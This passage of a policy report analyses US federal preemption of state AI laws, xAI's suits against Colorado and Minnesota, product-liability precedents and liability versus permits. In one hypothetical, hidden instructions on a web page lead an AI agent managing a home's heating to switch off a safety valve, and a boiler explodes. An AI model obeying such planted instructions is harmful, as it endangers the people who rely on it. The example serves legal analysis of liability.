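No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The state cannot later punish violations from that period. Both sides wanted the pause, and the judge did not assess whether the law was constitutional, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order as a federal court blocking the law.

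Colorado's legislators introduced their replacement for the act four days later, so the lawsuit may have hurried them. The replacement drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged, and EPIC notes that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

xAI does not have to request its injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. The docket showed no such request by mid-November 2026, and the case was still open. The pause could therefore last well beyond 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. It is less clear who benefits. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Colorado's promise as one not to enforce the act against xAI, but the judge's order does not mention any such limit.

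xAI's second case went worse. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification", the use of AI to create realistic images of intimate body parts that the original picture did not show. It took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, claiming that the law restricted speech because of its content. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

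On 31 July and again on 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue, which suggested it did not face immediate harm. The judge found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, but did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

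The executive route had produced an agreed pause in one state and nothing in the other. It might still succeed if an appeals court accepts xAI's speech claim. But the Colorado and Minnesota laws differ greatly from the state laws on frontier models, so defeating either might do little to help a company that objects to writing a safety plan.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to override state laws imposing undue burdens on AI. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, control where companies build AI infrastructure, and set rules for their own use of AI, but they could no longer regulate how companies develop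 AI.

The framework was a list of recommendations, so Congress still had to write the standard. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group CCIA, welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite lawsuits. Both reactions reflect the difficulty of writing a federal standard strict enough to persuade supporters of state laws to accept preemption without weakening the industry's reasons for wanting it.

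Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more specific bargain on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, hire outside auditors and let licensed private organisations assess how well they controlled catastrophic risks. State attorneys general could have helped enforce these duties. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

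Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, that is, turn their main ideas into national rules. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws.

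In some areas, states would also have lost binding rules and received weaker ones, or none, in exchange. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would override a California law requiring developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and keep transparency duties only for frontier developers. It would also override part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, and replace it with voluntary standards.

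Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state.

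The three-year limit did not satisfy critics, although it was much shorter than the original ten-year moratorium. AI can develop a lot in three years, and Congress could have extended the freeze before it ended. Still, the limit would have required Congress to revisit the subject instead of letting it avoid the subject for a decade.

In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt yet to govern frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July after seven weeks of consultation.

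The FRONTIER Act would displace state law only where it creates federal duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

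In return, developers would accept higher potential fines and duties that could reach smaller companies. California's law has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, while the bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single breach that lasted 30 days could bring a $30 million fine. The bill's middle tier of duties applies to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years. It could therefore cover a company too small for California's main duties, which start at $500 million in annual revenue.

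The bill would also set rules for how the federal government may stop a dangerous model. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or up to 90 days on a final finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and the company could challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. These protections became more valuable to developers after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June. But the department could perhaps avoid them by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

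Some critics of the June draft later supported the bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge was one of them, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from members of Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill overall but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, so without that change states might lose their rules months before the federal ones were complete. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers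 to report violations.

State enforcement would also not be fully independent of the federal government. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would let a state attorney general sue a developer that broke the rules on outside verification. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, so a state that distrusted the federal government could not be sure of controlling a case it had started.

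The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July, and the House did not pass it before the November election. Senate talks on a separate bill, which would have combined preemption with a power to block models, stalled in September.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that drops most of the remaining preemption. Under its "floor preemption", states could keep more protective laws. The revision also adds orders requiring a developer to correct specific faults, which could deal with a faulty safeguard without taking the whole model out of use. The July bill let the Secretary only suspend or restrict a model, although an order had to describe any repair that would end the danger. Trahan had not released the full text of the revision by the end of November.

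The table shows how much the preemption shrank in less than six months.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Revised FRONTIER Act, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules on developing AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules less protective than the federal ones |
| California's safety-plan law | Displaced | Displaced | Survives where it is more protective |
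| California's training-data law | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None in the official summary | Not yet clear |

The phrase "more protective" will be hard to apply. Suppose federal law required incident reports within a week, with heavy fines, and a state required them within a day, with light ones. The state rule would get information to officials sooner but might do less to make companies comply. Congress would need to say whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and who should compare them. If it left this to judges, developers might have to obey both laws for years while the courts decided.

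A floor also removes much of what the industry wanted from the bargain. If Oregon could add stricter audits to the federal ones, Heron's developer would face both federal duties and a patchwork of state rules. CCIA was not among the groups that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The November version offers CCIA less than the July bill did.

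### States' rights and the national market

State officials who oppose preemption make constitutional and practical arguments. DeSantis objected to the executive order on the constitutional ground that a president cannot cancel a state's laws. That is a good objection to the order, but he accepted that Congress could in principle override them. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides any state AI law that conflicts with it.

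The practical argument has had more influence in Congress. The 40 attorneys general, from both parties, warned that the moratorium would stop states from dealing with known harms and replace their laws with nothing. Sanders and her fellow governors liked most of the budget bill but wanted to keep the power to protect their residents from a fast-changing technology. Republicans have tended to emphasise children and artists, while Democrats have more often mentioned discrimination and consumer rights, but the moratorium could have covered either party's laws.

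Officials do not always divide along party lines. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the ten-year moratorium even though his state had one of the most ambitious AI laws. Weiser, also a Democrat, signed the letter against the moratorium and later had to defend Colorado's law in court.

Supporters of preemption reply that companies sell the same models nationwide. The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security. Obernolte says his bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law.

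Those numbers are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since most state AI laws impose no requirements on them. But the industry has trouble stopping new laws one at a time. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

The reply gets stronger as state rules become more demanding. A developer can publish one safety plan that satisfies both California and New York, but could not easily train one model to meet two conflicting standards or wait for several states to approve each release. This is a good reason for a single national rule on how companies build and release frontier models, but a poor one for a ten-year moratorium with no national rule. It hardly applies to a state law on how landlords use AI.

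### A Democratic House in 2027

Republicans could still try to pass preemption before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate unless they used another budget bill. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress.

A Democratic House is very unlikely to pass another bare moratorium. It will probably be friendlier to a federal floor, since House Democrats' main complaint about the June draft was its effect on state law. It could also hold hearings on the Justice Department's task force and try to cut the task force's funding, although the Senate and the president would have to agree.

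Passing a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto this one because he has asked for a single light standard. The House and the White House could block each other's versions indefinitely. State laws would meanwhile stay in force, and New York's takes effect two days before the new Congress meets.

Developers might still have reasons to accept a federal floor, even though it would not protect them from stricter state laws. Those that already follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois would face fewer new costs than they would have a year earlier. If the revised text keeps the July bill's limits on emergency orders, developers would also gain protection from the federal government.

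## What happens to state law and lawsuits once a federal permit exists?

A federal permit does not by itself stop states from regulating a product or injured people from suing its maker. The Supreme Court has treated state law differently across medical devices, drugs, nuclear power and pesticides, all of which need federal approval. The differences come mostly from the wording of the statutes, and partly from how free a company is to make its product safer after approval.

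### Medical devices

Until 1976, medical devices could go on sale without federal approval. California had required approval since 1970, and other states had their own device laws. After a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield caused serious infections and several deaths, Congress created a federal approval system. It also barred states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA can exempt state rules from this ban, but by 1995 it had granted only 22 exemptions, all for rules on selling hearing aids.

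The clause clearly displaced California's permits. Whether it also displaced lawsuits depended on how thoroughly the FDA had examined the device.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. To sell the lead, Medtronic had only had to show the FDA that it was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on this kind of clearance, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that Lohr could sue. The FDA had compared the lead with older ones but had never formally reviewed its safety, so it had set no design requirement that Florida law could contradict.

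Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery widened in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside it. He needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. His doctor had inflated the catheter beyond the limit on its label, but Riegel argued that its design and label were also at fault. This catheter had full FDA approval, and Riegel's side lost 8–1 at the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The FDA had found the design reasonably safe, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. The Court treated those conditions as federal requirements, and New York's rules on negligence and defective products as additional state requirements.

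Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules, because a state duty that matches a federal one adds no new requirement. But a patient whose device met every federal rule and still proved dangerous generally has no claim, and Congress created no federal compensation in its place. This limit applies mainly to devices with full FDA approval. In 2005 the FDA gave full approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 by the lighter route.

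Justice Scalia defended the result by arguing that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, quoted a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even the most thorough regulation may miss a problem. Both arguments apply to AI, but Ginsburg's is stronger there because a frontier model's dangers are hard to find before release.

A law that only required testing would probably leave developers open to lawsuits, as Medtronic was in Lohr's case. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would test Heron without deciding whether it was safe enough to sell. Even if Congress added the device statute's preemption clause to that bill, a developer would struggle to argue that the government had approved Heron's design.

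### Drugs

Congress has never written a similar clause for prescription drugs. In 2000 a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but did not tell doctors to avoid the injection method the clinic had used. A jury awarded Levine about $7 million, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the award 6–3.

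The Court's main reason was that Wyeth, which made the drug, could have obeyed both federal and state law. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth might have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning, but it had none. The Court also noted that Congress had known about lawsuits over drugs for decades and had chosen to add a preemption clause only for medical devices.

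Makers of generic drugs have much better protection. Gladys Mensing took a generic stomach medicine, developed a severe movement disorder, and argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning. Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so a generic company that wanted a new warning would have had to ask the FDA to request one from the brand-name company, as Justice Jackson later explained in her dissent in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law barred the suit because the company could not strengthen the label on its own.

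Two years later the Court extended this reasoning to a claim that a generic drug's design was defective. It rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug. As a result, a patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a company builds a tool for lawyers on top of Heron, and the permit allows only Heron's developer to change the model's safeguards. Like a generic drug maker, the company could argue that it had no lawful way to fix the fault.

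### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and, as Fu and Phillips-Robins note, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. Few states could match that expertise, and federal law largely bars them from judging radiation safety. But states still decide whether they need a power plant and what customers should pay for electricity.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may not block a reactor on safety grounds, but it upheld the ban because California said its concern was economic. If waste piled up without a permanent disposal site, plants might have to shut down, leaving customers with expensive or unreliable electricity. The justices declined to look for a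 hidden safety motive.

This leaves states considerable power if they can give an economic reason. A federal AI permit modelled on nuclear licensing might stop Oregon from testing Heron for dangerous abilities, but Oregon could still refuse a data centre that would strain its electricity supply.

*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) arose from the contamination of Karen Silkwood, who worked at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The company argued that federal control of nuclear safety barred the punitive award.

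The Supreme Court disagreed by 5–4. Congress had offered people injured by radiation no federal remedy, and the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have taken away their state remedies without comment. The justices acknowledged that it was awkward to bar states from regulating safety while letting their juries punish a plant for being unsafe, but concluded that Congress had accepted this.

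Part of the evidence was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress wrote on the assumption that victims of a nuclear accident would sue. Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover a catastrophe and companies would not build reactors without insurance. The Act requires each operator of a large reactor to buy a set amount of private insurance, which in 2024 was $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors contributing, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

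The Act caps the industry's liability at that total. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for the rest, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation but not to pay any particular amount. No American accident has come close to the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

In 1988 Congress gave federal courts power over lawsuits about nuclear accidents, though state law still supplies most of the rules. Several appeals courts have since ruled that a plant meets its duty of care if it stays within federal radiation limits. Those rulings take away much of what *Silkwood* preserved, because a victim must usually show that the plant broke a federal limit.

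### Pesticides

Under the federal pesticide statute, states may restrict the sale or use of a pesticide more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does, but they may not impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label had no cancer warning. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, the jury rejected his claims of negligence and defective design. Since 1991, the EPA has concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, and it has approved the label without a cancer warning. The World Health Organization's cancer agency considers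 glyphosate a probable carcinogen.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the label the EPA approved is itself a federal requirement, because a company must use it until the agency approves or requires a new one. A jury verdict requiring a cancer warning would add to that requirement. He relied heavily on *Riegel* because the clause in the device statute is nearly identical.

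Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that Missouri and federal law require the same thing, an adequate warning. She pointed out that under the statute, a pesticide's registration is no defence to a charge of selling it with a misleading or inadequate label. She gave the example of a Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. The EPA later penalised Monsanto because the product could leak onto people who followed the directions. Kavanaugh answered that the provision concerns only the EPA's own enforcement. Jackson's example still shows that the EPA can approve an inadequate label, but after *Durnell* only the EPA can act on the mistake, and people harmed by it cannot sue over the missing warning.

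Durnell argued that an approved label may become outdated. The Court thought the EPA could deal with this, because companies must report new evidence of harm, anyone can petition for a change, and the agency must review every pesticide at least once every 15 years. An AI agency would have to move much faster. If it missed a danger that emerged a month after release, and its approval blocked lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to fix the problem before the agency noticed it.

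The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) reports that Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, or very roughly $110,000 each. About 69,000 more were pending. The decision greatly strengthened Monsanto's position in negotiating those.

As Kavanaugh noted, a state can still ban the sale of Roundup outright. Missouri therefore has that option, even though it cannot require any addition to the label.

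Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. The Regulatory Review essay argues that it rested on one provision of one statute and shows little about the Court's wider views on federalism. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies in other industries with similar approval systems and clauses to invoke the decision. Both could be right. The decision would matter a great deal for an AI permit if Congress copied the pesticide clause, but much less if it wrote something else.

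### When Congress has chosen to displace state law

The statutes differ partly because Congress wrote them to solve different problems. Fu and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, find that Congress has usually displaced state law on new technologies to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one state's rules from spreading to the rest of the country, or to use federal expertise.

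Conflicting rules led Congress to create a single federal agency to control the skies in 1958, after military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules had collided. Congress has also acted to restrain one state. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, although most experts considered such food as safe as any other, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. Strict state AI laws could likewise prompt Congress to set a weaker federal standard.

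Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation of AI is strongest for model development, partly because federal agencies can attract technical experts far more easily than states can. They also find that Congress is most likely to act when conflicting state laws have started to multiply but are not yet entrenched. In September 2025, they saw no serious conflict among state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted safety laws for frontier models, but these are still fairly similar. The history therefore supports preparing a federal standard more clearly than displacing those laws at once.

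These examples provide less evidence about whether displacing state law worked well. The paper warns that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, and notes that critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation too much. A company might wait longer for one federal permit than for 50 state permits.

### One AI permit, drafted three ways

Suppose Congress requires a permit for Heron, and the agency grants one after testing how well the model resists hackers who try to take control of it. Dana, who lives in Oregon, lets Heron manage her heating. A hacker hides instructions on a web page, and Heron follows them and switches off a safety valve. The boiler explodes and burns Dana. She sues the developer, arguing that a careful company would have made Heron ask her before disabling safety equipment.

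| | Ceiling | Floor | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the statute provides | States may not impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones | States may impose stricter requirements and award damages | Nothing about state law |
| Could Oregon require its own permit? | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Could Dana sue? | Only in limited cases | Yes | Probably, if the developer could have added the safeguard without permission |

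Under the ceiling, *Riegel* and *Durnell* would probably defeat Dana's claim. The agency approved Heron without the extra safeguard, so an Oregon jury that demanded it would be adding a requirement. She would have a better case if the developer had changed Heron after approval in a way the permit forbade. Such changes could be more common with AI than with catheters, because developers update their models frequently.

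But she probably could not sue merely because the developer had lied to the agency to get its permit. In 2001 the Supreme Court barred a similar claim about a medical device, reasoning that the FDA should police fraud against itself.

The ceiling might also leave room for suits about dangers the agency never examined. In 2005 the Court refused to bar a suit by farmers whose crops a pesticide had stunted. According to Kavanaugh in *Durnell*, it mattered to that decision that the EPA had not checked whether the pesticide worked. If the AI agency tested Heron only for hacking and weapons risks, a user harmed by its bad medical advice could make the same argument.

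Congress could also write a narrower ceiling. If the ceiling displaced only a state "law or regulation", the words in the boat safety statute, Oregon could not require its own permit, but Dana could probably still sue. A sentence expressly preserving claims for damages would make her ability to sue much more certain. Congress could therefore create a single national permit without taking away injured people's lawsuits, although developers will probably ask for both the single permit and protection from lawsuits.

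Dana's position is much better under the floor, though she would still have to prove that Heron was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The developer could show the jury its federal approval as evidence that it had been careful. It might also argue that the permit barred changes to the approved version of Heron, so adding the safeguard would have been illegal. Congress could prevent that defence by letting developers strengthen safeguards at once and report the change afterwards, as drug companies can with warnings.

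If the statute is silent, the case could depend on the same detail, whether the developer needed the agency's permission to add the safeguard. Dana could rely on *Wyeth* if it didn't, and the developer could rely on *Mensing* if it did. Oregon's own permit would be at greater risk than her lawsuit, because judges might decide that Congress had taken over the testing of frontier models, as it did with radiation safety, but still allowed claims for damages.

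It could take years to find out. Riegel's case reached its final ruling almost nine years after he sued, and Durnell's took more than seven.

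## Can lawsuits do the work of a permit?

Lawsuits can prevent some of the harms a permit is meant to prevent, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. They work best when the company can afford to compensate its victims and the victims can prove who harmed them. The disasters that supporters of permits fear most, such as an engineered epidemic, may meet neither condition. American courts have also decided very little about when an AI developer must pay.

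### When liability works better than regulation

The standard comparison of lawsuits and regulation comes from the economics of accidents. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which one controls a risk better: knowledge of the risk, the ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost.

Liability works better than a permit when a company knows more about its risks than officials do, because the company can then choose the precautions that are worth their cost. AI developers generally know their own models best, but officials may know more about who might misuse them, since some of that information is classified. If nobody foresaw a dangerous ability, neither the fear of a lawsuit nor a regulator's checklist is likely to have prevented the harm.

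Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when a company is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for all the harm it might do. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster.

Regulation also works better than lawsuits when victims might never sue. They may not know what harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If criminals lock a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn that they used Heron, especially if they ran a downloaded copy.

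Liability usually costs less to administer than a permit system, because courts act only after someone claims to have suffered harm, while a permit agency has to examine harmless models too. But lawsuits are expensive. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that people injured by asbestos had received about 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on asbestos claims.

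Shavell concluded that the law is broadly right to leave typical torts mainly to liability and to directly regulate serious hazards to health or the environment. A frontier model can cause both kinds of harm. Bad tax advice resembles a typical tort, while help with a biological weapon is more like a leak from a chemical plant.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $500 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Society would gain $900 million from the precaution, or $400 million after subtracting its cost.

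Whether the company buys the precaution depends on how much it saves in expected damages.

| The company's position | Expected damages without the precaution | With it | Saving | Worth $500 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | Yes |
| Has only $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | No |
| Can pay in full, but courts hold it liable half the time | $500 million | $50 million | $450 million | No |
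| Has only $10 billion, and courts hold it liable half the time | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | No |

If courts doubled the damages, a company that could pay in full but lost only half its cases would save $900 million and buy the precaution. This would do nothing to deter the company with only $10 billion, because it has no more money to lose.

A permit that required the precaution would work in every row, provided the agency knew about it. If the agency instead required a useless precaution that cost just as much, society would lose $500 million. For this reason, Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either liability or regulation can be the better method.

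The example leaves out some things that matter in practice. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could probably pay $100 billion over time, so lawsuits should deter them more than they deter a start-up. Executives also care about their reputations and don't want to bankrupt their company, even if the law limits what it can lose. But nobody knows the real probabilities, so a company that wants to release a model can easily persuade itself that the risk is small.

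### What an injured person must prove

Most claims against an AI developer would rest on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test, any of the four companies in the table would be negligent if it skipped the precaution, though three of them would save money by skipping it.

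Suppose criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues Heron's developer for negligence. The developer might reply that it had no duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts sometimes impose such a duty when the crime was foreseeable, and the developer's own tests would be strong evidence that it was, because they showed that Heron could help with an attack on a hospital. OpenAI is making a similar defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

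Heron's developer might also argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's, which would help but might not be enough. In 1932 Hand held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The hospital would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without Heron, but the criminals might have succeeded with another model. The developer could also argue that the criminals' own decision to attack was the real cause. Many states also bar negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so a patient injured during the shutdown might have a better claim than the hospital.

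Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that their conduct did not cause it.

Product liability can be easier to prove because it depends more on the product than on the company's behaviour. When a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer can be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was careful. If the alleged defect is in the design, the injured person often has to show that a safer design was feasible. That might be easy if Heron's developer had tested a safeguard and left it out to save computing power.

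But strict liability applies to products, and courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, leaves room to treat software as a product if companies distribute it much as they do physical goods. A chatbot fits that description fairly well, because millions of people use the same system and no human professional adapts it to each customer.

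### Could Section 230 protect developers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It covers only information provided by "another" person or company, not content that the website helped to create. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer would have trouble showing that someone else provided them. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect content that AI generates. The Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230 and has not ruled on the question since.

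Developers have a better argument when a chatbot merely quotes or summarises a web page. They could also argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote in its training data, but that would stretch the law a long way. A developer that argues in one case that the answers are its own protected speech will also have trouble arguing in another that somebody else wrote them.

Social media companies rely on Section 230 more directly than AI companies do, because their users write most of the posts. But in February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that the law did not protect TikTok from the state's claim that the app's features harm children (Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)). Judges who separate a platform's design from its users' posts could also separate a chatbot's design from its answers.

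### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far came in a case that never reached trial. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

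Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that software is not a tangible product (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. She also found that, by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which was enough for a duty of care at that stage.

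The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that point that the chatbot's output was speech. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, on the theory that Google had helped build the model inside the app. If other courts accept this theory, Heron's developer could be liable for a defective app that another company built on Heron.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the industry. He argues that nobody can separate a defect in an app from the words the app produces, and that the component theory would push companies to stop letting outsiders build on their models. He also thought the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that objection a month later when it upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas. Separating design from content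 remains difficult because designing a safer chatbot usually means changing its answers.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused Sewell's death, and other judges need not follow the ruling.

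### Raine v. OpenAI

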